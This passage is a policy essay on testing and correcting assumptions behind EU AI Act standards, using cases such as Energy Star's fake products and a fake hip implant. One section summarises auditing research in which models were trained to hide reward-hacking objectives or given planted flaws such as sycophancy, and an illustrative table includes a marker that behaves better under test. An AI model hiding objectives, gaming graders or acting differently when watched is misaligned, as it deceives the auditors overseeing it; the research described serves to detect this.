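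| The provider writes down the misuses it foresees | Outsiders with the same documents quickly find serious omissions | A consumer organisation |
| The system keeps behaving as it did during the analysis | Logs that show new kinds of action after release | Engineers who run such systems |

An audit question can easily miss all of these. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 9 into questions for providers. One asks for a list of the foreseeable misuse scenarios they have identified. However long the list, it would not show an auditor how many scenarios the provider had missed. Another asks what methods and evidence the provider used to analyse the risks, which gives the auditor more to examine.

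The committee should start with the weakest assumption, because the argument needs all four. Suppose the assumption about foresight has a 50% chance of being true and each of the others has a 95% chance. If they are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.95³, or about 43%. Making the other three certain would raise this only to 50%, while raising the weak one to 80% would bring it to about 69%.

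The assumption most likely to fail, especially for agents, is that the provider can foresee the risks. Nannini and colleagues say that a provider's risk management has to consider which of an agent's actions need human involvement and which the agent takes alone. This would uncover many risks, but harm can also come from combining actions that are harmless individually. An agent with 12 tools can use them in 1,728 three-step sequences, and the provider can't think through each one for every employer.

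The committee could estimate how much providers miss by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams separately list the harmful misuses of the same product, and someone counts how many appear on both lists:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) ÷ number on both lists

If one team lists 20 misuses, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 are missing. If only 3 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100 and the teams have found 32, so about 68 are missing.

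The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every misuse is equally easy to think of. But both teams tend to list the obvious misuses, which makes the estimate too low. The committee should therefore take only mild reassurance from a large overlap, though a small one should still worry it.

The committee could try this on a CV-ranking tool, an exam marker and a scheduling agent. If the lists for the agent barely overlapped, the committee could require providers of agents to limit what their products can do, as well as list what might go wrong. It could also state in the standard that clause 6.2 is not enough by itself for agents.

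The committee has missed the best moment to publish such an argument. In Germany, the public could comment on CEN-CENELEC's draft from 11 September to 11 November 2026. The catalogue lists the standard for publication on 30 March 2027, so there is still time to examine a few clauses before then. The rest could wait for the next version.

### Objections from drafters and lawyers

Many clauses have no single rationale, because committee members agreed on the words without agreeing on the reasons. Holloway and Graydon believed that speculating about reasons would almost certainly have derailed their project. A committee that discusses its reasons could lose months and might have to drop some clauses.

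A committee can record more than one reason for a clause. One member may support a test because it finds errors, and another because it makes companies document their work. The committee can list what each reason assumes without choosing between them. If none of the reasons gives grounds to think the clause will protect applicants, it is better to learn this before companies start relying on it. Because its standards are already late, JTC 21 could reasonably write out the argument only for clauses whose failure would defeat the purpose of the law.

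Publishing reasons also creates legal risks. If the committee reported that two members doubted whether recruiters notice bad rankings, a rejected applicant's lawyer could quote this against a company that had followed the clause. Members might then keep their doubts to themselves. The Commission also doesn't want standards to interpret the law, so officials might object to a rationale that explains what Article 9 means.

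The committee could put the argument in a separate document that places no duties on companies. In *Rationales for Standards*, Huehn favours keeping rationales non-binding, partly because a second explanation could contradict the requirement. This reduces the legal risk but doesn't remove it, because a court might still read the document. Some of that risk is useful, because it gives a company that can see that an assumption is false for its product a reason to do more than the clause requires.

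The most serious objection is that people who write an argument for safety look for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft already had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the work on it had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

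Rushby calls confirmation bias the main objection to assurance cases. He recommends vigorous review by several people with different points of view, who search for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), and he would keep their challenges and the replies as part of the case. Someone other than the author should therefore do this search, which works only if the committee gives the reviewers enough time and is willing to change the clause.

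### Whether assurance cases find errors

There is little good evidence on how well assurance cases work. Habli and colleagues found that most of the available evidence comes from literature reviews, interviews with practitioners and accounts of large projects that amount to "little more than detailed anecdotes". Companies rarely publish their cases, and researchers lack controlled comparisons. Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, which did much to develop the method, so they had little incentive to understate the evidence for it.

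They also point out that writing out the argument should be compared with other uses of the same time and money. Some engineers would prefer detailed standards for each industry, and most other safety activities have not been shown to be effective either.

Explicate '78 is encouraging but limited evidence. It showed that two researchers could find assumptions in a standard that some of its critics had overlooked. It did not find a fatal flaw in DO-178C or show that aircraft became safer as a result. It also examined a finished standard, so it can't show whether a committee would have written a better one by following the six steps.

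To test more directly whether writing out the argument helps, researchers could give several groups of experts the same draft clauses, some of which rely on assumptions known to be false, and ask half of the groups to write out the argument behind each clause. If those groups found no more false assumptions than the others in the same time, committees would do better to spend that time testing their clauses on real products.

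## Testing standards and auditors with products that should fail

A good way to test a standard's clauses is to assess a product that everyone has agreed beforehand is unfit. Because of that agreement, the committee can't easily explain away a pass. If an assessor rejects the product, the tester learns which check it failed.

A product that should fail can pass for several reasons, so the tester has to decide in advance what to put in the application. Suppose the hiring company's software is right only 60% of the time, but the company claims 95% accuracy. If the software gets a certificate, the scheme relies on applicants to be honest. If the company truthfully reports 60% and the standard requires 90%, a pass means the assessor missed or ignored the evidence.

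The tester can also submit a truthful file for software that meets every clause of the standard but is unfit for use. For example, the recruiters might be trained and able to press a stop button, but notice only one wrong ranking in ten. An assessor who passes this software has applied the standard correctly, so the fault is in the standard.

### A petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star is an American government label for products that use less energy than similar ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes in *Energy Star Program* (2010) how it tried to get the label for products that didn't exist. Its investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and submitted 20 products.

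| Result | Products | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 15 | Alarm clock, refrigerator, computer monitor, room air cleaner |
| Refused | 2 | Ventilating fan, compact fluorescent bulb |
| No decision | 3 | Battery charger, decorative lights, "electric office hammer" |

The investigators submitted a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator through an automated system. Officials later said that probably nobody had read the description, because the efficiency figures were plausible. The monitor got its label within 30 minutes. The air cleaner's picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached.

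All the invented figures met the label's criteria, so the test mainly showed whether anyone verified them. The scheme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. Officials checked with the outside testers for the fan and the bulb, and rejected both products. For the air cleaner, they asked whether it met a safety standard on ozone and accepted an emailed yes. They made no decision on the decorative lights.

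The clock may also have exposed a gap in the criteria. A manufacturer could truthfully report that a petrol-powered clock uses very little electricity, so checking that figure in a laboratory might not have prevented its approval. To reject the clock, someone had to notice that electricity was the wrong thing to measure.

GAO did not test the controls that apply after sale, such as complaints from competitors and checks on products in shops. These controls might eventually have caught some of the 15 products, though government inspectors had already criticised the controls as weak.

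In April, a month after the investigation became public, ACHR News' *EPA and DOE Announce Changes to Bolster Energy Star Program* (2010) reported that officials would review every application individually and that companies could no longer get the label before they had an approved product. By the end of the year, manufacturers would need results from an accredited laboratory for every type of product. From January 2011, independent bodies had to certify each product, and EPA's *December 2nd General CB Training Presentation* adds that they would also retest some products after certification.

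The investigation was only partly responsible for the changes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the label with the Department of Energy, had already published a plan for independent testing in December 2009. In a 2011 follow-up, GAO traced the main changes to an agreement the two agencies had made in 2009. But individual review and the restriction on the label closely match what the investigators found, so the investigation probably influenced those two changes.

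### A hip implant modelled on a recalled one

In October 2012 the medical journal BMJ and the British newspaper the Daily Telegraph published a test of the notified bodies that certify medical devices in Europe. Their reporters had invented an all-metal hip implant, the Changi TMH, modelled on one that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010. The journal's editor, Godlee (2012), explains in the editorial *Undercover action* that the reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies and eventually submitted a dossier to one.

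The reporters lied about who they were but disclosed the hip implant's danger. According to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), the dossier stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body. An assessor therefore only had to understand the reported test results to recognize the danger, without having to detect a false figure.

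ICIJ's *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants* recounts that the dossier went to EVPU in Slovakia, which accepted the design and said it would approve the implant subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. The visit would have stopped this application because there was no factory. But a real company with the same design might still have passed, because a well-run factory can reliably produce a dangerous implant.

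Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* says a Czech body also gave provisional approval. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, told the reporters that ITC was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', though ITC later said it had fully complied with the law. Only four of the 14 bodies raised concerns about the implant, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a specialist news site.

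Hungary's health authority investigated the country's certification bodies and cleared them. It found that they knew about the risks and had not issued a certificate, signed a contract or made an offer, because they had too little data about the device (Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources, *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*). This finding is a reasonable objection to counting all 14 bodies as having assessed the implant. Most of the evidence concerns how they talked to a potential customer, and the evidence about assessment comes from one full dossier and a few provisional answers.

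It is also hard to divide the blame between the assessors and the law. Andrew Miller, who chaired the Commons science committee, complained in the British parliament that manufacturers could get implants approved using clinical data from similar devices (Hansard, 2013). If the law allowed this for an all-metal hip, ITC's defence may have been correct, and stricter assessors would have solved only part of the problem.

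The test's effect on later law seems to have been small. The European Commission had published a draft device law on 26 September 2012, a month before the story appeared, and it already included unannounced audits and a ban on applying to several notified bodies at once. In 2013 the Commission also tightened supervision of notified bodies, but Obelis' *More Supervision on Notified Bodies by NEW 920/2013 Regulation* links this to the earlier scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone.

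The industry responded first. In *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*, the notified bodies' association, Team-NB, announced that it had agreed to make its voluntary code of conduct mandatory for members. The final law, which the EU adopted in 2017, added expert panels that double-check some assessments. It left private notified bodies, which manufacturers still pay, in charge of approving implants. ICIJ attributes this mainly to lobbying by device makers.

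### AI models with planted flaws

AI researchers have run similar tests on people who audit models. In "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the automated grader that scored its answers, and to hide this. They asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

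This suggests that auditors need more than chat access, which matters for any scheme that gives assessors only the access a customer has. But only one team had this restricted access, so lack of skill or bad luck might also explain its failure.

Later in 2025, Bricken and colleagues made this test repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a wider range of models and flaws. They planted each of 14 flaws, such as inventing citations or agreeing with users who are wrong, in four versions of a model, for a total of 56 models. Their agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses about the flaw and succeeded if any was right.

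The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only use ordinary conversation, and 58.0% with the best additional tool. The average across all tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the flaw into the model. An auditor who practised only on the easiest models could therefore become far too confident. The agent's success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, when it could also read reports from another automated audit, partly because it followed up suspicions raised in the reports instead of exploring for itself.

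The agent's success rate varied widely between flaws. Using conversation alone, it identified a model that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but one that deferred to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, so a current model might do much better. But every model in the benchmark had a planted flaw, so these results don't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model.

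*AuditBench* tests auditors and their tools. Its auditing agent had no standard to apply and no certificate to issue, so the agent's failures can't reveal a bad clause in a standard.

### Ten flawed systems and three assessors

A trial of an AI standard could combine these methods. The organisers would build or obtain ten working systems, each with one documented flaw that makes a particular assumption false. They would write a truthful file for each and submit all ten to several assessors. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

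| System and its flaw | Assumption that the flaw makes false | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker whose errors recruiters rarely notice | A person can catch errors | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Emotion detector that matches its labels but not people's feelings | The labels are true | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Scheduling agent that also ranks applicants | The stated purpose describes the use | Missed | Caught | Missed |
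| Exam marker that is more careful in tests | Tests predict behaviour in use | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Tutoring agent whose marks slowly drift | The system stays the same | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| CV ranker with full records of a poor test | The company's test measures the right thing | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Loan scorer whose errors fall mostly on immigrants | The overall error rate describes everyone | Caught | Caught | Missed |
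| Benefits checker that fails in one city | Pooled results describe each customer | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Face matcher whose second reviewer copies the first | The two reviewers are independent | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Emergency call sorter with an outdated file | The file describes the current version | Caught | Caught | Caught |

All three assessors missed the flaws in the top two rows, which suggests the standard is at fault. To check, the organisers should read the relevant clauses. If the oversight clause requires only a training record, the assessors applied it correctly and the committee has to change the clause. If it requires a measured catch rate and nobody looked for one, the assessors need better training or more time.

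Where only some assessors caught a flaw, the clause covering it may be vague enough for them to interpret it differently. Assessors A and B each caught six of the ten flaws, and together they caught eight. Asking each of them how they found the flaws the other missed could be the cheapest way to improve the standard.

C caught only two flaws, but the organisers should be cautious about concluding that C is worse than A. The two disagreed about four systems, and A was right each time. If they were equally good, one of them would still be right all four times in one case out of eight.

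The trial also needs sound systems, because an assessor who rejected every system would catch all ten flaws. Ideally, these would be repaired versions of the flawed systems, so that an assessor has to respond to the flaw itself. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) similarly checked its AI auditors on both clean runs and five runs in which an agent had gamed its evaluation.

The organisers should count a flaw as caught only if the assessor identifies it. A refusal because of a missing signature would not show whether the assessor had noticed the mistaken assumption. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested AI auditors by planting false claims in research reports. It numbered the claims so that it could score the auditors' answers against a key, without anyone having to judge whether an answer was close enough.

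Notified bodies could assess the face matcher. Providers of hiring software assess their own products, so for the CV rankers, the organisers could ask compliance teams at several companies to assess the files as if the software were theirs.

### What ten out of ten would prove

Suppose an assessor catches all ten flaws. If the assessor misses a share *m* of such flaws, the chance of catching *n* in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

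*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an assessor catches all ten flaws in a test, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 26%, so it could still be missing about a quarter of similar flaws. Buyers need the miss rate to judge what a certificate is worth. If the assessor misses one of the ten, the limit rises to about 39%. To get the limit below 10%, the assessor would have to catch 29 out of 29, and to get it below 5%, 59 out of 59.

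Submitting the same ten systems to three assessors produces 30 results but covers only ten flaws. The calculation also assumes that these ten are a random sample of the flaws that matter. The organisers picked flaws they had thought of, so a perfect score is no evidence about an assumption that nobody has questioned.

Small trials are much better at exposing bad schemes than at confirming good ones. An assessor who misses all ten flaws in a trial probably catches no more than about a quarter of such flaws, which is inadequate. Energy Star certified 15 of the 17 invented products it ruled on, and that sample was large enough to show that the scheme rarely verified manufacturers' figures.

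### Cost, consent and legality

In the hip investigation, notified bodies quoted between €2,750 and €50,000 for a certificate, Medical Xpress reports. At those prices, submitting ten flawed systems and ten repaired ones to each of three assessors would cost between €165,000 and €3 million, plus the cost of building the systems. Fees for AI could be quite different. A committee with less money could start with the three assumptions it trusts least, which would take 18 assessments instead of 60.

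An assessor who knows which files are fake will probably examine them more carefully, so the trial works best if the files arrive unannounced. Assessors could still consent in advance if a public authority made it a condition of designation that they will receive some test files each year, much as airport screeners know that some of the threats on their screens are fictional. Assessors should also be paid for the work and have a chance to dispute the result before publication, since the organisers may have misjudged a system.

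Without such an agreement, the tester may break the law. Energy Star's forms warned applicants that false statements to the government are a crime, and the AI Act sets fines for misleading a notified body in reply to its request. A public auditor can get legal authority for a test, while a journalist or researcher takes a larger risk. Godlee justified the hip test by saying that it was in the public interest and that the reporters could not have got the information any other way. The BMJ's ethics committee had also approved the plan.

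The organisers also have to keep the systems away from real users. Companies that found two of the fake Energy Star manufacturers on the label's website tried to buy their products. An AI trial needs working software, so any certificate should be void from the start, and the organisers should tell the authority that keeps the public register.

### When assessors learn the flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that human auditors can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Assessors may also talk to each other, and a certifier that has seen the ten flaws could add them to its checklist and do very well the next time without getting better at finding other flaws.

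The organisers can reduce this problem by publishing the assumptions but keeping the systems secret. The trial does some good if assessors learn that it checks whether people notice errors and start asking every company for a measured catch rate, but not if they learn only that a particular fictional company's CV ranker is faulty. Each round should therefore test the same assumptions with new systems and add a few unannounced assumptions.

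Testing AI auditors requires extra precautions. *DiscoveryAgent* ran each automated audit in a fresh environment with no memory or network access, so that an auditor could not look up the answers or remember them from an earlier run. Published flaws can still end up in a later model's training data. An assessor's tools can also change between trials, so *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends recording the version of every auditing agent and prompt and re-evaluating them periodically. An assessor that passed a trial in March and switched models in June would have to repeat the trial.

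## Noticing and correcting a wrong assumption after adoption

A standard that does well in a trial can still fail later, as systems and the people who use them change. Someone then has to notice the failure and get the rule changed. Hospitals had evidence of the problem with pulse oximeters in their records for years, but nobody was responsible for looking for it.

### Signs that an assumption is failing

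RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, pick out those that could fail within the planning period, and choose a "signpost" for each, which is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption has become more or less likely to fail. They then plan "shaping actions" to influence whether the assumption holds and "hedging actions" to prepare for its failure. For the hiring software, a shaping action would be to limit how many rankings a recruiter reviews in an hour, and a hedging action would be to keep enough staff to read CVs without the software.

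The oil company Shell was once considering an expensive platform for North Atlantic gas, which made sense only if gas prices stayed high. Prices could fall sharply if European countries dropped their informal 35% limit on the Soviet Union's share of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners therefore chose the rise of certain people, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan, as an unusually clear signpost of a political thaw. In 1985 Gorbachev made Agenbegyan his chief economic adviser.

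Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, adapted the method to safety. Her paper *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or become dangerously weak, and that someone has to act. At the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, staff had turned off the refrigeration for a toxic chemical and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, so the alarm could no longer give an early warning. Auditors had reported many of the plant's faults two years before the 1984 disaster, but the company did not make sure that anyone fixed them. A useful indicator therefore needs a threshold that the people being monitored can't change unnoticed, and a named person who must respond.

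Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. NASA was gathering 600 measurements a month on the Space Shuttle programme before it lost Columbia, and according to Leveson none of them helped predict the loss.

Leveson would consider monitoring any assumption that could plausibly fail, however unlikely that seems, because engineers often estimate probabilities badly. The Boeing 787's batteries were expected to fail once in 10 million flight hours, but two failed in the first 52,000. Dewar and colleagues let planners drop assumptions from a long list if they are unimportant or unlikely to fail. In a 2002 book with the same title, Dewar concentrates on assumptions that are both "load-bearing" and vulnerable. A standards committee could reasonably narrow its list too, as long as it drops assumptions because little depends on them and not because it feels sure they are true.

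Little evidence supports either method. Dewar and colleagues consider their method a success because planners found it useful, and Leveson relies mostly on accidents whose warning signs are obvious in hindsight. But a short register of assumptions takes so little work that it is probably worth trying.

### A register for three AI assumptions

The levels in this register are illustrative. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

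| Assumption | Sign of failure | Who watches | Level that forces a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters catch at least 80% of wrong rankings | They miss planted errors | The employer, every quarter | They catch fewer than 35 out of 50 |
| The scheduling agent only schedules | The agent opens CVs | The provider, using access logs | It opens one CV |
| Models trained with under 10²⁵ operations are less dangerous than those above | They do well on tests of dangerous abilities | The AI Office, after each major release | One of them outscores half of the models above the threshold |

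The level in the first row is below 40 (80% of 50) because recruiters' results vary by chance. Recruiters whose true rate is 80% would catch fewer than 40 errors in about 42% of quarters, so with a level of 40 the employer would keep reviewing a process that worked. They would catch fewer than 35 in only about 3% of quarters. If their true rate fell to 60%, the employer would notice in about 90% of quarters.

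A small employer might need years to collect 50 results. The provider could combine results from several employers, but this might hide an office where recruiters approve everything.

The register should also state what happens when an assumption proves wrong. In the first case, the provider would stop counting human review as a safeguard in its risk file until the employer had fixed the review. In the second, the provider would remove the agent's access to CVs and reconsider whether the agent is high-risk. In the third, the Commission would consider designating the model and changing the threshold.

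### What incident reports would miss

The AI Act has two mechanisms for noticing problems. Under Article 73, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 72, the same providers must collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale.

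Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission has published a reporting form and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

Incident reports should work well for sudden, visible failures. If a benefits system stopped paying everyone in one city, people would complain within days. But when the hiring software wrongly ranks a qualified applicant 300th, the applicant only gets a rejection. Neither the applicant nor the employer knows the software made a mistake, so nobody reports it. The scheduling agent would not appear in the reports either, because its provider decided it wasn't high-risk.

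Authorities may also see each incident in isolation. The 2026 amendment helps when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, because the company will usually report to the AI Office, which can compare the incident with others involving that model. But companies that build on another company's model report to national authorities, perhaps in different countries, and it's possible that none of them will realise the fault is in the model. Article 73 also doesn't require anyone to report incidents to the committee that wrote the standard.

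Legislators postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 73. The hiring company will therefore probably have nothing to report before those rules start to apply in December 2027.

Monitoring after sale could detect much more, because the provider can measure things that nobody complains about. A monitoring plan that included quarterly results from planted errors would reveal failing oversight, while counts of crashes and complaints alone would not.

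The Commission was originally going to set a binding template for these monitoring plans, but under the amendment it will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Legislators wanted to let companies adapt their monitoring to their own organisation. This is reasonable for most of the plan, but if every company measures oversight differently, no one can compare the results. The template could at least recommend one common measure for each assumption the rules depend on.

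### The legal means of correction

The right remedy depends on whether the mistake is in the standard or in the Act. The table lists the main options, roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Means | Who can use it | What they must show | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The Commission | No formal test, but guidance can't contradict the Act | Usually months |
| Citation with a restriction | The Commission | Part of the standard falls short of the law | Little extra time if officials notice before citation |
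| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament | The standard doesn't fully meet the requirements it is meant to cover | No fixed limit; about nine months in the case below |
| Withdrawal of the reference | The Commission, after an objection | The same, but too serious for a restriction | Similar, plus any transition period |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Standards are missing, late or inadequate, and no cited standard covers the requirement | Unknown, because the Commission has not used them for the Act |
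| Amendment of the Act | The Commission proposes; Parliament and Council decide | Enough votes | About eight months in 2026; over three years for the original Act |

Guidance is the easiest tool to use. The Commission could explain, for example, that oversight is "effective" only if someone has measured how many errors reviewers catch. The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which covers deployers, so it could advise employers on recruiters' workload. But guidance leaves a cited standard in place, so a company that follows the standard still gets the presumption of conformity, even if the Commission now thinks a clause is too weak.

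A formal objection can remove that presumption. To object under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards, a member state or the Parliament sends the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission consults experts and can keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. After a withdrawal, companies can still follow the standard, but they have to prove separately that they meet the law.

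If part of the standard is restricted, a facial recognition company also needs a notified body to assess its compliance with that part, instead of assessing itself. The hiring company would still assess itself and would only need better evidence.

The Commission can write common specifications to replace a flawed standard, but only where no cited standard covers the requirement, so it would probably have to restrict or withdraw the flawed standard first. Providers that don't follow the common specifications must justify a solution that is at least equivalent.

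Some numbers and lists in the Act are easier to change than the rest. The Commission can adjust the training compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. If the third assumption in the register proved wrong, legislators would not have to reopen the whole Act.

### Blind spots around earth-moving machinery

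The European standard EN 474-1 covers the safety of machines such as excavators. After fatal accidents at work in Germany, one person sent the European Parliament two petitions arguing that drivers of machines built to the standard could not see enough. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015) records what followed.

The visibility test had two parts, which Malcolm Kent, of a British trade association, described in iVT International in December 2015. One part checked what the driver could see at ground level on a circle 12 metres around the machine. In the other, testers moved a 1.5-metre-high post around a rectangle one metre from the machine. The standard didn't require drivers to see anything between those two lines, although they could usually see a good deal there. It also allowed large blind spots behind the machine, which were the petitioner's main complaint. The test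 protected people only if those blind spots didn't matter on a building site.

The Commission notified a formal objection on 27 March 2014, according to CECE (2017), the European association of construction equipment manufacturers. The machinery law allowed either the Commission or a member state to start this procedure. Officials and national representatives then examined the standard and concluded that it did not ensure that drivers could see well enough to work without risk to themselves or others. On 7 January 2015 the Commission restricted the standard's citation, with effect from 28 January. Clause 5.8.1, on visibility, no longer gave a presumption of conformity, but the rest of the standard still did.

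The objection took effect ten months after notification, not counting the time the petitioner had already spent. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, says manufacturers then had to provide more detailed evidence on visibility. It also recommended cameras over mirrors where drivers have no direct view.

KHL's *Earthmoving machine uncertainty* (2015) reports that the manufacturers' German trade association complained of confusion about what the law now required. CECE (2016) pointed out that no national authority had acted against the machines over visibility, and argued that the restriction did not mean the machines were dangerous, only that manufacturers might have to do more than the standard's minimum. That is a fair reading of the restriction, but the lack of action is weak evidence that the machines were safe, because the authorities had reason to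 presume that machines built to the standard were lawful.

Replacing the clause took much longer than restricting it. The measuring method came from an international standard, ISO 5006, and Kent reported that countries outside Europe saw less need for extra mirrors and cameras. In October 2021 the European Commission cited a newer version of EN 474-1 with a restriction that mixed up the visibility problem and a separate fault in the couplers that attach tools. More than seven years after the first warning, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022) separated the two faults and kept the visibility restriction for hydraulic excavators.

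An objection to an AI standard would be harder to win than one based on fatal accidents and a blind spot that anyone can measure. To challenge a clause on human oversight, a member state would need something like the results of planted-error tests at several employers that followed the clause fully. If their recruiters caught only 30% of the errors, the state could argue that the clause fails to deliver the effective oversight that Article 14 requires. But if the evidence showed that nobody could oversee such software well, the fault would lie in Article 14, which a formal objection can't change.

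### What the 2026 amendment corrected

Legislators had a good opportunity to correct the Act itself in 2026, before most of the high-risk rules applied. The Commission had proposed the amendment in November 2025 as part of a package to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Its clearest correction is in the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, which has applied since 2 December. The ban depends on what a system foreseeably produces as well as on its stated purpose. The same approach would suit an agent that starts ranking job applicants although that was not its stated purpose, but legislators did not extend it to the high-risk rules.

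In another provision, legislators relied more heavily on intended purpose. Whether AI in a product is high-risk depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks. However, legislators kept a safeguard under which a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. Software that a lift manufacturer sells to save energy would still count if a fault could move the lift while its doors were open.

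The amendment also corrected an assumption about who causes bias. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to look for bias. Legislators accepted that deployers can cause bias too, and that it occurs in other AI systems, so they extended the permission to deployers and to other AI systems under the same strict conditions. If no other data would do, an employer could now use sensitive data to check whether its recruiters' use of the rankings disadvantages an ethnic group, though it isn't required to check.

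The change to the duty on AI literacy is harder to judge. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support this understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Legislators may have been right that the old duty was unrealistic for small firms, but assessors are more likely to accept attendance records as proof of compliance under the new wording.

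The amendment's changes to the rules on human oversight, risk management and testing were mostly to the dates. Recruiters who miss wrong rankings today will probably still miss them in December 2027. Legislators also left the compute threshold and the exclusion for testing before release unchanged. Keeping the exclusion is easier to excuse, because they signed the text on 8 July, the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face.

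In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) reports that industry finds the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups think it goes too far. The European Parliament defended the amendment, saying it helps companies comply and keeps the law's main provisions.

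Parliament's description is accurate, but keeping the main provisions also keeps any false assumptions in them. The delay did correct one assumption, that standards and national authorities would be ready by August 2026. For the rest of the high-risk rules, the preamble discusses costs, delays and legal clarity much more than whether the requirements would protect people. Legislators could not yet study the rules in practice, but experiments on human oversight had already given them reason to doubt Article 14.

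### Reviews and expiry dates

Under Article 112 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must reconsider the list of banned practices and the high-risk uses in Annex III every year. It must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. If an assumption fails at a random time between these evaluations, the next one will come two years later on average. Annual evaluations would cut this to six months, but they would take four times as much work and might become a formality.

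Frequent changes also burden companies and assessors. A small company that sells hiring software may have one person who deals with compliance, and each new clause could require new tests and documents. Assessors have to retrain staff and may judge similar systems differently while they learn. For example, in 2021 the Commission replaced one version of EN 474-1 with another without a transition period, and the next year it had to reinstate the old version retroactively to give manufacturers time to adapt. For other machinery standards that it replaced in 2022, it allowed 18 months.

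Companies can see these costs and complain about them through trade associations. Rejected applicants can't easily see how a stable rule that doesn't work harms them, so legislators are likely to hear more about the costs to companies than about the harm to applicants.

An expiry date would shift some of the effort to the rule's defenders, who would have to show that it should continue. The amendment contains a mild version of this. The Commission's new powers to adopt delegated acts last five years, but they renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. A strict expiry date would put more pressure on everyone, but standards for the AI Act arrive so late that one could expire before its replacement was ready.

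A better compromise would be to keep most clauses stable and attach conditions to the few that the standard most depends on. For example, the presumption of conformity from following a clause on human oversight could end after four years unless someone had published data on how often human reviewers caught errors at employers that follow it. A result below the level in the register would start a review sooner. If the clause failed, companies could have 18 months to adapt, or less if people were being seriously harmed.

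The committee would also need a quick way to change a single clause. CECE (2025) complains that when manufacturers tried to correct one impractical test in the current EN 474 series, one of the Commission's consultants wanted all thirteen parts updated first. Another had already rejected the draft for a reason CECE considers mistaken. CECE has an interest in lighter checks, and the consultants may have had good reasons for wanting consistent references. Even so, the committee could correct the dangerous clause first and update the references at the next routine revision. Small firms would then have one new clause to read instead of thirteen new documents.
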